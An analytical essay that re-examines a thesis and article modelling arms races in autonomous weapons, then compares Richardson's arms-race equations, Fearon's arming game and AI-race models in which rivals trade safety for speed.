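At mid-range values and excluding training, the operators of one system cost the leading state about $790,000 and the trailing state about $55,000, a ratio of 14 to 1. The leading state uses about five times as many operators and pays nearly three times as much for each. So when staffing costs hold the leading state back, the reason is partly its ethical standards and partly its higher wages. The trailing state would still have the advantage of lower wages if it adopted the same standards.

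The ranges also overlap. If the draws are independent, the leading state needs fewer operators than its rival in about 6 per cent of the runs, so it is not the stricter state in those runs.

As in the simple personnel rule, operators bring no benefit in this model, so more human control can only make a force more expensive. A high staffing requirement does not limit autonomy either, so the leading state's machines can reach the top of the ten-level scale while the state still pays people to supervise them.

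The operators also make their state look more dangerous. In the model, each state counts its rival's military personnel when it judges the threat, and states recruit people only to operate and maintain their systems. A leading state that puts more people in charge of its drones therefore appears to be building a bigger army, which gives its rival a reason to arm. In reality, the extra supervisors might well reassure the rival.

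### When a race starts

The model has more than 60 uncertain parameters, and Wilmes had good data for only some of them. She therefore used exploratory modelling, which uses computational experiments to analyse complex and uncertain systems, according to the documentation of her software, EMA Workbench (2026). She ran the model 5,000 times, each time with a different combination of parameter values, and the combinations were spread evenly over the parameters' ranges.

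In about 40 per cent of the runs, defence spending as a share of GDP rose fast enough to count as a race (more than 50 per cent in five years). In 79 per cent of the races, spending rose that fast in both states; in 9 per cent, only in the leading state; and in 13 per cent, only in the trailing state.

Many of these races are unrealistic. In 29 per cent of all runs, at least one state's defence spending exceeded 46 per cent of its GDP, a level Wilmes calls extreme, and all of those runs count as races. Of the remaining runs, about 15 per cent are races. The frequency of races also depends heavily on the parameter ranges. When Wilmes halved the lowest value of each parameter and doubled the highest, 75 per cent of the runs were races.

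To find out what the races had in common, Wilmes first used the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). This algorithm starts with all the runs and narrows the range of one parameter after another, so that races make up a growing share of the remaining runs. It identified four conditions: the leading state reacts quickly, and the trailing state reacts quickly, starts with a small military, and overestimates its rival's autonomous systems. But these conditions describe only about a quarter of the races. When she applied PRIM to the races that only one state drove, she found the results no better than a guess.

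She then compared the average value of each parameter in runs with and without races. In the runs with races, the leading state spent more of its military budget on autonomous systems at the start, and the trailing state had fewer weapons, needed fewer staff and improved its AI faster. These averages show that the conditions are more common in races, but not which of them would cause a race alone or which matter only in combination.

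Wilmes and van Waas describe the usual course of a race. The trailing state sees a gap in military power and invests to close it. It buys most of its systems late, so they contain newer technology than the leading state's large stock of older systems. As long as its own systems are clearly better, the leading state cares little about how many its rival has. Once it loses or nearly loses that advantage, it starts buying in large numbers, and the trailing state responds in kind. Spending then either levels off or climbs until the simulation ends.

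### Who wins

The winner is the state with the higher product of number of systems and average effectiveness in year 30. The leading state does much worse in runs with a race:

| Type of run | Share of races | Leading state wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both states drive the race | 79% | 22% |
| Only the leading state drives it | 9% | 24% |
| Only the trailing state drives it | 13% | 32% |
| No race | – | 50% |

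Wilmes concludes that the leading state should stay out of races and that the trailing state should start them. The table does not support this advice, because neither state in the model chooses whether to race. Races happen more often in runs where the trailing state's AI improves quickly and its staffing costs are low, and both would help it overtake the leading state even without a race. To test the advice, Wilmes would have to repeat the runs that had races, using the same parameters but a leading state that did not respond to its rival. The leading state might then win more often, or it might fall behind sooner.

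The leading state wins half of the runs without a race, even though it starts with a larger economy and usually with more and better systems. This record is also weaker than Wilmes and van Waas suggest when they write that it keeps its advantage in most of these runs.

### A ceiling on autonomy

Wilmes tests two kinds of strategy, running each version 1,000 times. In the first, both states accept a ceiling at level five, where a person must still approve each action. In the second, the leading state obstructs its rival. The last column of the table follows from the other three and does not appear in the thesis.

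| Strategy | Runs with a race | Races the leading state wins | Other runs it wins | All runs it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Ceiling from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Ceiling from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Ceiling once one state passes level five | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |
| Leading state restricts its rival's researchers and components | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
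| Leading state restricts its rival's funds | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
| Leading state restricts all three | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Both states restrict each other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

A ceiling on autonomy shifts the competition from quality to quantity. Without one, a state whose systems are more autonomous than its rival's can feel safe with fewer of them. Once both have reached level five, a state that feels threatened has to buy more systems. Less autonomous systems also need more operators, and since each state sees its rival's personnel as a threat, the two also compete in recruitment. Extra operators cost the leading state more, which helps explain why it wins only 10 to 15 per cent of the races under a ceiling.

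For this reason, Wilmes argues that a ceiling is bad for the leading state. But a ceiling also makes races less common, and the leading state does much better when there is no race. If the ceiling applies from the start or from year 15, these two effects cancel out. The leading state wins about as many runs as it does without a ceiling, while the number of races falls by 40 or 25 per cent respectively. A leading state that disliked racing would have good reason to accept such a ceiling.

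Wilmes's text is gloomier than her table. She writes that under a ceiling the leading state wins only a third of the time, and she says in places that a ceiling leads to more races than no policy, but her figures show that races are less frequent under a ceiling. Wilmes and van Waas also write that competition on quantity alone makes arms races worse. They may mean that the remaining races are more intense, but the only effect they report is a fall in frequency from 40 to 29 per cent.

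All of these figures depend on both states obeying the ceiling. Wilmes doubts that they would, because inspectors cannot count autonomy the way they count missiles, and a military can quickly adopt civilian products that have no ceiling.

### Obstructing the trailing state

The leading state can obstruct its rival in two ways. It cuts off the rival's funds when the rival has as many autonomous systems as it does. Wilmes suggests that a government might do this by spreading stories about "killer robots" to turn the rival's public against its own military. If the rival's systems are as good as its own, the leading state cuts off the rival's supply of skilled researchers and critical components, which Wilmes suggests it might do through trade embargoes or by offering the researchers better jobs. She also mentions the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists as the most brutal option.

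Restricting only researchers and components backfires, much as a ceiling does. The trailing state relies on numbers instead, and the leading state wins 18 per cent of the races rather than 24 per cent. Restricting funds works much better, and restricting all three works best.

Even then, one run in ten contains a race. The leading state wins every race in which its own spending surges, but only 71 per cent of those in which only the trailing state's spending does. Races driven by the trailing state alone make up 46 per cent of the total under this strategy, which is surprising given that the leading state is cutting its rival's funds. Wilmes attributes a jump in the trailing state's spending to staffing costs. Its systems are less autonomous and need more people, so it recruits and trains heavily early in the run. Some of these apparent races may therefore reflect little more than staffing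 costs.

In one run that Wilmes describes in detail, the trailing state overtakes its rival in numbers, loses its funds, shrinks, and recovers once the leading state lifts the restriction. This happens four times, and the leading state's spending falls throughout. The trailing state wins in the end because its rival is too slow to restrict the quality of its systems shortly before year 30. The result might have been different if the simulation had stopped a few years earlier or later.

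The leading state's best strategy fails in about 15 per cent of runs, so it does not guarantee a win. Even a state that was sure to win might still have to race.

When the trailing state retaliates with the same restrictions, races disappear and the leading state wins 97 per cent of the runs. Races disappear almost by definition, because a race requires states to increase their spending by half in five years, and they cannot do that while they keep cutting each other's funds. The leading state probably wins because of its head start. It begins with more autonomous systems in about 98 per cent of the possible combinations, and it stays ahead if both states then struggle to expand. The two governments remain rivals, since each still sabotages the other in response to what the other builds.

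In the model, the restrictions cost nothing and always succeed. In practice, they can fail. Wilmes notes that Dutch chips have turned up in the Iranian drones that Russia uses against Ukraine, despite export sanctions. She also warns that relations would probably worsen if a state were caught interfering.

In the 3 per cent of runs that the trailing state still wins, the leading state needs even more operators than usual. Wilmes calls this "too much" human control, but does not say how many operators are too many. She and van Waas suggest that the leading state may be wise to reconsider its standards if they seriously hold it back. The model is a poor basis for this advice, because it includes the cost of operators but not the accidents they might prevent. Neither publication reports a test in which the leading state lowers its standards and nothing else changes.

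### Reactivity and the trailing state's standards

Both publications recommend that a third party, such as the United Nations, calm the two states so that they react less to each other. The evidence comes from a parameter for how long each state takes to change its desired margin of superiority. Wilmes varied this time between 0.7 and 2 years from run to run, and in runs with races it was shorter than average for both states. This is only an association across many runs, because she did not slow down one state's reactions while holding everything else constant. The model also has no third party.

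This parameter measures how soon a state reacts, whereas reactivity in the runaway race described earlier meant how strongly it reacts. The model's separate parameter for each state's sensitivity to its rival's production is closer to that meaning, but Wilmes does not mention it when she describes the conditions for a race.

Faster reactions may also make races more common partly because of how Wilmes defines a race. A state that raises its spending by half over five years meets the definition. If it makes the same increase at a steady rate over seven years, its spending grows by only about 34 per cent in any five-year period, which is too little to count. Slower reactions could therefore keep a buildup from counting as a race without reducing the number of weapons that either state ends up with.

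The recommendation to raise the trailing state's ethical standards has weaker support. In runs with races, the trailing state tended to need fewer staff, and Wilmes infers that there would be fewer races if it needed more. But no experiment raises its standards to the leading state's level. The trailing state needs at most two operators per system in the experiments, while the leading state needs up to ten.

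Wilmes's own explanation is that a trailing state with few personnel is weaker, so it sees a larger gap and arms to close it. This also has little to do with ethics. In the model, extra operators might therefore prevent a race by making the trailing state feel stronger. But they would also make the trailing state look more threatening to the leading one and use up money it could have spent on weapons. Wilmes does not separate these effects.

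### Where the thesis and the article disagree

The article draws on the same experiments as the thesis, but its summary differs in several places.

| Subject | Thesis (2023) | Article (2024) | What the reported results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of races | About 40% of runs | "Most" runs in the abstract, about 40% in the results | About 40% |
| Races the leading state wins with no strategy | 24% | 26% | 24%, the average across the three types of race |
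| Effect of a ceiling | Separate figures for three start dates | One set of figures | The article's figures match the average of the three |
| Whose reactivity undermines the leading state's strategy | The leading state's | The trailing state's | The leading state's |
| Best strategy for the leading state | Restrict funds, researchers and components | Combine "regulation and influencing" | Restrictions without a ceiling |

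The disagreement about reactivity matters most, because it determines which government a mediator should try to calm. Wilmes finds in the thesis that, when the leading state restricts its rival's funds, researchers and components, the leading state reacts faster in the races that remain than in runs without races. That finding is about whether a race occurs, whereas the article's conclusion is about who wins. There, Wilmes and van Waas name a highly reactive trailing state as one reason that the leading state loses despite its strategy, but they give no result for that claim. Elsewhere they report, as the thesis does, that both states react quickly in races.

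The article's wording on the best strategy could also mislead a reader, because "regulation" elsewhere in the article means the ceiling on autonomy. Neither publication reports runs that combine a ceiling with restrictions on the rival. The 87 per cent success rate in races is for restrictions alone.

The role of the leading state's economy is unclear even within the thesis. Wilmes reports that the leading state's economy grows faster than average in races, but much more slowly in the most extreme ones. Since extreme races make up about two-thirds of all races, both statements can be true only if growth is very fast in the remaining third. According to the article's abstract, races occur except when the leading state has a strong economy and the trailing state cannot develop advanced systems. Fast growth in a rich country might discourage its rival or frighten it, and the published figures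 do not show which effect is stronger.

### What the model leaves out

Wilmes based the model's structure, and many of its numbers, on interviews with defence experts living in the Netherlands. Most worked at TNO, and the others came from the Dutch army's robotics unit, the Netherlands Defence Academy and companies that make autonomous systems. She tried to include politicians and peace organisations but could not arrange interviews. She says that she identifies the leading state with the West and calls a strategy good when that state wins. A Chinese or Indian team might have given the trailing state different aims and numbers.

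The model has no war, trade, diplomacy or third states. Wilmes included trade in an early version, where it could calm the rivalry by making the states depend on each other or intensify it by making one of them richer. He later removed it because rivals would not sell each other military systems, which is a reasonable argument about drones but does not cover trade in other goods. Without third states, the trailing state cannot get chips from a friendly country when its rival cuts off the supply, so the restrictions probably look more effective than they would be.

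The states' biases also stay constant throughout a run of Wilmes's model. A state that overestimates its rival by 25 per cent in the first year still does so in year 30, however much it has spent on weapons because of the error. By contrast, Wilmes cites the Cold War "missile gap", when American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more ballistic missiles, as a misperception that changed over time.

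The states in the model follow rules that never change. A government keeps raising its defence budget past 46 per cent of GDP, when a real one would probably have faced a revolt or sought a treaty long before. In one run, the trailing state keeps racing even though the leading state's systems are more than twice as autonomous as its own from year eight onwards, whereas Wilmes thinks a real state would probably reconsider. A leading state that is losing because it employs too many operators cannot decide to employ fewer.

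## How much does the leading state's reactivity matter?

Wilmes's simulation links races to fast reactions by both states, but it cannot isolate the effect of the leading state's reactions. Richardson's arms race model can, because it has only six parameters and two of them are the states' reactivities. In his model, a very reactive leading state may set off a runaway race or do little harm, depending on how its rival reacts and how heavily the cost of arms weighs on both.

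### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be the leading state's stock of arms and *y* the trailing state's. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each stock changes:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

In the first equation, *k* is the leading state's reactivity, or how much it arms per year for each weapon its rival has. Upkeep costs reduce its yearly arming by *a* for each weapon it already has. Its grievance *g* adds the same amount whatever the rival does, and is negative if the state is content. The trailing state's *l*, *b* and *h* work the same way.

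The leading state's stock stops changing when *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, and the trailing state's when *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b*. Putting the second into the first gives the one point where both are at rest:

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

If *a* = *b* = 1, *k* = 0.8, *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 1, then *ab* − *kl* is 0.6, and the model settles at an equilibrium of *x* = 3 and *y* = 2.5.

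To see why they stop there, suppose the leading state acquires one extra weapon. The trailing state eventually responds with *l*/*b*, or 0.5 of a weapon, and the leading state responds to that with *k*/*a* times as much, or 0.4. The leading state's next two additions are 0.16 and 0.064, and its total increase approaches about 1.67 weapons. Each round is *kl*/*ab* times the size of the one before, so arming settles if *ab* exceeds *kl* and grows without limit if *kl* exceeds *ab*.

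The algebra gives the same result. The distance from the resting point grows or shrinks at two rates, which are the solutions of *λ*² + (*a* + *b*)*λ* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. Both rates are real numbers, with sum −(*a* + *b*) and product *ab* − *kl*, so when *ab* is larger than *kl*, both are negative and any disturbance dies away. When *kl* is larger, one rate is positive. In the example, the rates are −0.37 and −1.63 a year. If *k* were 3, one rate would be +0.22, and the stocks would eventually double about every three years.

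The next table changes the leading state's reactivity and keeps everything else fixed.

| Leading state's *k* | *kl* | Leading state's arms at rest | Trailing state's arms at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.75 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 10 | 6 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 58 | 30 |
| Above 2 | Above 1 | Runaway | Runaway |

Increases in *k* enlarge the leading state's arsenal most near the threshold. Raising *k* from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 1.25 to the arsenal, while the same increase from 1.5 to 1.9 adds 48. A government that extrapolated from the first change would badly underestimate the second.

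### The product of the two reactivities

The threshold of 2 for the leading state's *k* comes from the trailing state's reactivity of 0.5. If that reactivity fell to 0.2, the threshold would rise to 5. A leading state with a *k* of 4 and a rival with an *l* of 0.2 settle at 25 and 6, but two states that each have a reactivity of only 1.1 never settle.

So a mediator who wanted only to prevent a runaway race could try to reduce either state's reactivity. Halving either one in the main example lowers *kl* from 0.4 to 0.2. But the choice affects the balance of arms. Halving the leading state's reactivity leaves it slightly behind its rival, at 1.75 to 1.9, while halving the trailing state's leaves the leader ahead, at 2.25 to 1.6. A leading state would therefore have good reason to want the mediator to start with its rival.

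The head start does not affect how many weapons each state ends up with. A leading state that began with 100 weapons to its rival's 10 would still end with 3 to 2.5, because starting stocks do not appear in the formula. In the example, the leader stays ahead only because it is more reactive.

Cheaper arms can have the same effect as a more nervous government. If only the leading state's restraint from cost, *a*, falls from 1 to 0.5, the resting point moves from 3 and 2.5 to 18 and 10. Autonomous weapons that need fewer operators could plausibly lower *a*. But Smith warns that *a* might equally represent bureaucratic inertia or how fast a state moves towards a target, and cheaper drones would not obviously change either.

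The equations can also describe loss of human control, with *x* and *y* as the shares of military decisions that each state hands to machines. If *g* and *h* are 0.1 and the other values are those of the first example, the leading state delegates 30 per cent of its decisions and the trailing state 25 per cent. With a *k* of 3, both shares would grow without limit if they could exceed 100 per cent. Instead the leading state, which is the more reactive, hands over all its decisions, and the trailing state stops at 60 per cent, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6.

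### Reacting to levels, gaps and increases

Grievances affect how far the states arm but not whether the race grows without limit. If the states in the first example destroyed all their weapons, they would rearm until they were back at 3 and 2.5, because their grievances alone would still lead each to add arms at a rate of 1 a year. Richardson concluded that disarmament does not last unless the grievances are satisfied.

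Two states can also race when both are contented, meaning that their grievances, *g* and *h*, are negative. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, points out that if *kl* exceeds *ab*, such states have an unstable resting point at which both hold weapons. If *k* = *l* = 2, *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = −1, each state has one weapon at that point. Two states that start with 1.5 each arm without limit, and two that start with 0.5 each disarm. Richardson suspected that people often mistake this defensive reaction for aggression.

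Richardson also tried a version in which each state reacts to the gap between the two arsenals. The leading state's equation becomes *dx/dt* = *K*(*y* − *x*) − *ax* + *g*, and the trailing state's has the same form, with a reactivity of *L*. Arming now always settles, because (*a* + *K*)(*b* + *L*) exceeds *KL*. He judged this version inadequate because arms races do happen, though he thought such rivalry had some effect.

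The result depends on both states aiming for parity. The states in Wilmes's simulation want a margin of superiority, and adding one to Richardson's second version makes a race that never settles possible again. Let *K* = *L* = 1, *a* = *b* = 0.1 and *g* = *h* = 1. If both states aim for parity, they settle at 10 each. If the leading state aims for 1.2 times its rival's stock and the rival still aims for parity, they settle at 230 and 210, more than 20 times the parity level. If both want the margin, they never settle.

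States might instead react to each other's increases and ignore existing stocks. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) finds that in such a model, the restraint from cost no longer determines whether arming settles. Both states return to their normal level if each answers an increase with a smaller one. As in Richardson's original model, one state's weak reaction can offset an aggressive opponent's. Beckmann and colleagues find the version based on increases more plausible, and it would suit a leading state that has long lived with a large rival arsenal and worries only when that arsenal grows.

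### Reactivity as a choice

The states in Richardson's model, like those in Wilmes's simulation, follow fixed rules. Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the states in Richardson's model don't choose how much to arm or whether to attack.

A payoff like the one behind the earlier best response of 10 + *y*/2 can also produce Richardson's equations, which answers part of the objection. If the leading state's payoff is *x*(*ky* + *g*) − *ax*²/2 and it keeps adjusting its arsenal to raise that payoff, it will behave as Richardson described. The two states' best responses are straight lines, with a slope of *k*/*a* for the leading state and *l*/*b* for the trailing state. Arming settles if the product of these slopes is below 1.

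In a game, reactivity is the slope of a state's best response, and it can be negative. Economists call actions strategic complements if one side doing more makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less.

A contest for a fixed prize can contain both. Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, and the prize is worth 100 to each. Because the leading state has better technology, a unit of arms costs it 1, while the trailing state pays 4. Their best responses are:

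*x* = 10√*y* − *y* for the leading state, and *y* = 5√*x* − *x* for the trailing state

Each state's arms equal its best response when *x* = 16 and *y* = 4, so this is the equilibrium. If the trailing state raised its arms from 4 to 5, the leading state's best response would rise from 16 to about 17.4. If the leading state went from 16 to 17, the trailing state's best response would fall from 4 to about 3.6, and at 25 the trailing state would stop arming. The leading state responds to an increase in its rival's arms with a larger increase of its own, but the race doesn't escalate indefinitely because the trailing state then reduces its arms.

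A high *k* is much less alarming in this contest than in Richardson's model. The trailing state competes less because the prize is fixed and falling behind only lowers its chance of winning it. If falling behind meant invasion, the trailing state might compete harder instead.

States can also react to arms they expect a rival to acquire. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that almost certainly have the preferences of a stag hunt, so each arms if it expects its rival to. Under some conditions, both are certain to arm. A state that has responded little to its rival's past purchases may still react in this way.

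Smith reports another difficulty, which Brito and Intriligator raised in 1999. Richardson's equations implicitly assume that extra military effort brings constant or declining returns. If a new technology brings increasing returns, the strongest state can extend its dominance in that technology, while other states have a reason to try a different one. A leading state might then see no response in drones from its rival because the rival was spending on something else.

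### A race in which the trailing state must respond

In Fearon's game, arms accumulate from one period to the next. In each period, each state decides whether to buy one more unit of arms, sees what the other has done, and then decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. The winner takes over the loser, which gets nothing from then on.

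If conquest is valuable enough and building cheap enough, two identical states build until neither could win by adding a unit while the other stood still. They stop at the smallest whole number above 1/(*m* − 1):

| Superiority needed to win, *m* | Arms at which both states stop |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 each |
| 2 | 2 each |
| 1.5 | 3 each |
| 1.1 | 11 each |
| 1 | Never |

Whether the race persists here depends on the advantage of attack, *m*. When *m* is 1, both states build in every period and never fight, so the race never ends. At any higher value the race stops, even though each state would have armed in response to a dangerous build-up by the other.

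Suppose that *m* is 1.5 and the leading state has 5 units to its rival's 4, which would happen only if one state departed from its equilibrium strategy. If only the leading state builds, it has 6 units to 4 and can conquer its rival. If the trailing state is sure to build, the leading state would waste its money by building too. But if the leading state is sure not to build, the trailing state doesn't need to build either. Neither can follow a predictable plan, so each decides at random whether to build, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between building and not building.

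By Fearon's formulas, the trailing state is far more likely to build than the leading state. If each state has an income of 10 per period, a unit of arms costs 2, conquest raises the winner's income by half, and each state values next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's, the trailing state builds with a probability of about 96 per cent and the leading state with one of about 0.2 per cent. Arming is pointless for the leader because the trailing state is so ready to respond.

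Unlike in the contest for a prize, the trailing state does not back down here, because falling further behind threatens its survival and one more unit is enough to remove the threat. A very reactive trailing state therefore makes the situation safer in Fearon's game but brings a runaway race closer in Richardson's model.

The two states in that example differ only in how much they have built. When they also differ in ability or aims, Fearon finds that the equilibrium involves chance and war becomes possible. If one state can build faster, it tends to end up with more weapons. If one state wants conquest and the other wants only security, the security-seeking state arms more on average, because the state that wants conquest gains little from an army it cannot use. Arsenal size is therefore a misleading guide to the states' aims in this case.

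Fearon's game leaves out the running costs of weapons, which slow the arms buildup in Richardson's model. It also lets each state see what its rival has built before either attacks. New targeting software is easier to hide than a fleet, so with AI the trailing state may struggle to respond in time.

### How well the equations fit the evidence

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He treated trade between the alliances as a constant that offset their arms, and assumed that both sides were equally reactive and equally restrained by cost. Adding the two equations then gives a straight-line relationship between total military spending and its yearly increase.

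The four available points lie very close to such a line. Total spending rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Averaged over each pair of consecutive years, it exceeded £195 million by about £7 million, then £15 million, £32 million and £69 million, roughly doubling each time. The line's slope is about 0.73, so *k* exceeded *a* by 0.73 a year, which made this a runaway race.

Four points are very few, and treating the alliances as identical makes it impossible to tell which was more reactive. The separate budgets in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* look less regular. German spending fell from £63.1 million in 1909 to £62.5 million in 1911, while French spending rose from £48.6 million to £57.1 million. German spending then jumped to £95.4 million in 1913. A delayed reaction or a change of policy would explain this at least as well as a steady *k*.

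Smith also points out that accelerating budgets on both sides do not prove that the two countries are reacting to each other. Each country's arms industry might be pushing up its spending, or both countries might fear a third. Researchers must also choose exchange rates, time lags and a measure of arms, which gives them many ways to reach the result they expect.

Most later tests have not supported the model. Most of the twelve pairs of countries in *Arms Race Modeling* showed no interdependence. The best-known other candidates are India and Pakistan. Smith describes evidence of a stable pattern of action and reaction in their spending from 1962 to 1997, which seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Even the earlier pattern is open to dispute, because *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) cites work by Oren in which the apparent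 race disappears once the analysis uses levels of hostility between the two countries.

Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some long-run connection between the two countries' military spending, but not the kind that Richardson's model predicts.

*Determining Military Expenditures* also looks at 136 countries between 1988 and 2003. Higher spending by a country's rivals went with higher spending by that country, but the effect was small and statistically insignificant. In a sample that left out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, spending by all the countries that matter to a state's security, friendly or not, had a clear positive effect on that state's own spending. States may be copying their neighbours' equipment, or responding to a dangerous region as a whole. Averages over so many countries could still hide a few pairs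 of countries that react strongly to each other.

Beckmann and colleagues applied the equations to data on events in the 1998 to 2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. One of the model's important predictions failed, and they concluded that the model is of limited use for describing how conflicts escalate. This failure counts less against the equations as a model of peacetime arming, which is what Richardson designed them for. Smith adds that these critics take the equations very literally, while many economists use them to organise ideas.

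Reactivity may also change over time, which is a more basic problem. In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, Dunne and Smith consider it unlikely that the reaction parameters are constant, and find that the empirical literature largely bears this out. If a leading state's *k* rises in a crisis and falls after an election, a race could be unstable one year and stable the next. An estimate of *k* from past budgets would then predict future reactions poorly. It would also miss any reaction that consisted of giving machines more authority at no extra cost.

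## How does the trailing state's valuation of control change the outcome?

If a trailing state can catch up by taking less care, its response to its rival depends on whether it would rather accept a greater risk of disaster or let the rival win. Its reactivity does not explain this preference. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an equilibrium model of this choice. The model describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but it also fits two states racing for a decisive military system.

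### A race decided by capability minus safety

Each state has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Human control counts as safety here if it slows a state down and makes a disaster less likely. A state's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the state with the higher score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, and the loser's safety level has no effect on that probability.

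A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if either state causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A state with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins safely, and one with an enmity of 1 considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out enmities above 1, at which a state would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

Suppose that the leading state's capability is greater by *D*, that both states know this, and that the leading state chooses a safety level of *s*. The trailing state can respond in two ways:

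- It can let the leading state win. The leading state avoids disaster with probability *s*, so the trailing state expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leading state. To get the higher score it needs a safety level below *s* − *D*. If it goes only just below, it expects almost *s* − *D*.

The trailing state does better by undercutting if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. It therefore leaves the leading state alone when *s* is at most *D*/*e*.

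The leading state wants the highest safety level at which it still wins. If ties go to the leading state, that level is *D* above the trailing state's. The trailing state cannot go below 0, so the leading state never has to go below *D*. For every *s* from *D* to the smaller of *D*/*e* and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the leading state chooses *s* and the trailing state chooses *s* − *D*.

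With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leading state's safety level is between 0.3 and 0.5. If the leading state chooses 0.5, the trailing state expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from losing and slightly less from undercutting. If the leading state raised its level to 0.6, the trailing state would expect 0.24 from losing and almost 0.3 from undercutting, so it would undercut.

Both states do worse at the bottom of the range, where the chance of disaster is 70 per cent instead of 50. The leading state's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the trailing state's from 0.2 to 0.12. Neither state can do better by taking more care on its own, because the leading state would lose the race and the trailing state is losing it anyway.

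Armstrong and colleagues give only the highest equilibrium in the range, *D*/*e*. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. One reason to accept this formula is that rivals might reach equilibrium, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest, by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to each other. If both start from full safety, this process stops at 0.5, where the trailing state no longer wants to undercut.

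A trailing state that takes no precautions also runs a pointless risk. If the leading state unexpectedly chose a safety level of 0.4, the trailing state would win with a system certain to cause a disaster. At a safety level of 0.2, it would lose, but its expected payoff would be 0.16. Still, two states that began with few precautions could remain at the bottom of the range.

Reducing enmity makes a large difference when enmity is high. If each state's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then by the paper's formula, lowering both states' enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average risk of disaster from about 67 to 42 per cent.

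Enmity can have less effect if the winner takes less of the prize. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which AI firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half of the prize, and the firms consider the donation 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.6 then has the effect of 0.33, and with a gap of 0.3 the leading firm's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In a military race, a believable promise to leave the loser its territory and government might have a similar effect.

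### When the two states differ in enmity

Armstrong and colleagues give every competitor the same enmity and mention unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. The extension here uses their payoffs but is not a published result.

The trailing state's choice between losing and undercutting involves only its own enmity, *e*ₜ, so it tolerates any safety level up to *D*/*e*ₜ. Now suppose that the trailing state has a safety level of *z*. The leading state can win with a level of *z* + *D*, or lose and expect *z*(1 − *e*ₗ), where *e*ₗ is its own enmity. Winning is better for any *e*ₗ from 0 to 1. Even a leading state that did not mind losing would want to win, because it would be the safer winner. The leading state's enmity therefore has no effect on the range, and for a gap of 0.3 the upper limit is:

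| Trailing state's enmity | Leading state's highest safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

In this model, diplomacy would have to convince the trailing state that losing was bearable. Improving only the leading state's feelings towards its rival would achieve nothing.

The rivalry coefficient in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* resembles enmity, but it does not affect how careful the states are, because the payoffs in that model do not include disaster.

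### A trailing state that deploys early

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the trailing state never wins in equilibrium. It makes the race dangerous only by being ready to undercut the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a trailing state that may deploy a risky technology and may cause the disaster itself.

In each period, each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. Each state either waits or tries to deploy a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. If both try, the state with the more powerful version goes first. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides who goes first. The race ends when one state wins or causes a disaster. Otherwise, each state may learn more before the next period.

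| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *α* | Chance that a state gains a knowledge level after each period |
| *δ*₀ | Chance of disaster when a state deploys the most powerful version it can |
| *δ*₁ | Smaller chance of disaster when it deploys a version one level below that |
| *σ*₁, *σ*₂ | Chance that a level 1 or level 2 version fails harmlessly (*σ*₂ is smaller) |
| *e* | Enmity, between 0 and 1 |
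| *q* | Cost to each state of a race that never ends (less than *e*) |

The winner gets 0, the loser −*e*, and both get −1 in a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it cannot cause a disaster or fail for technical reasons.

In a simplified case, the trailing state has one chance to deploy a level 1 version before its rival wins. If it waits, its payoff is −*e*. If it tries, it causes a disaster with probability *δ*₀ and fails harmlessly with probability *σ*₁, after which its rival wins, so its expected payoff is −*δ*₀ − *σ*₁*e*. Trying is better if *e*(1 − *σ*₁) is greater than *δ*₀.

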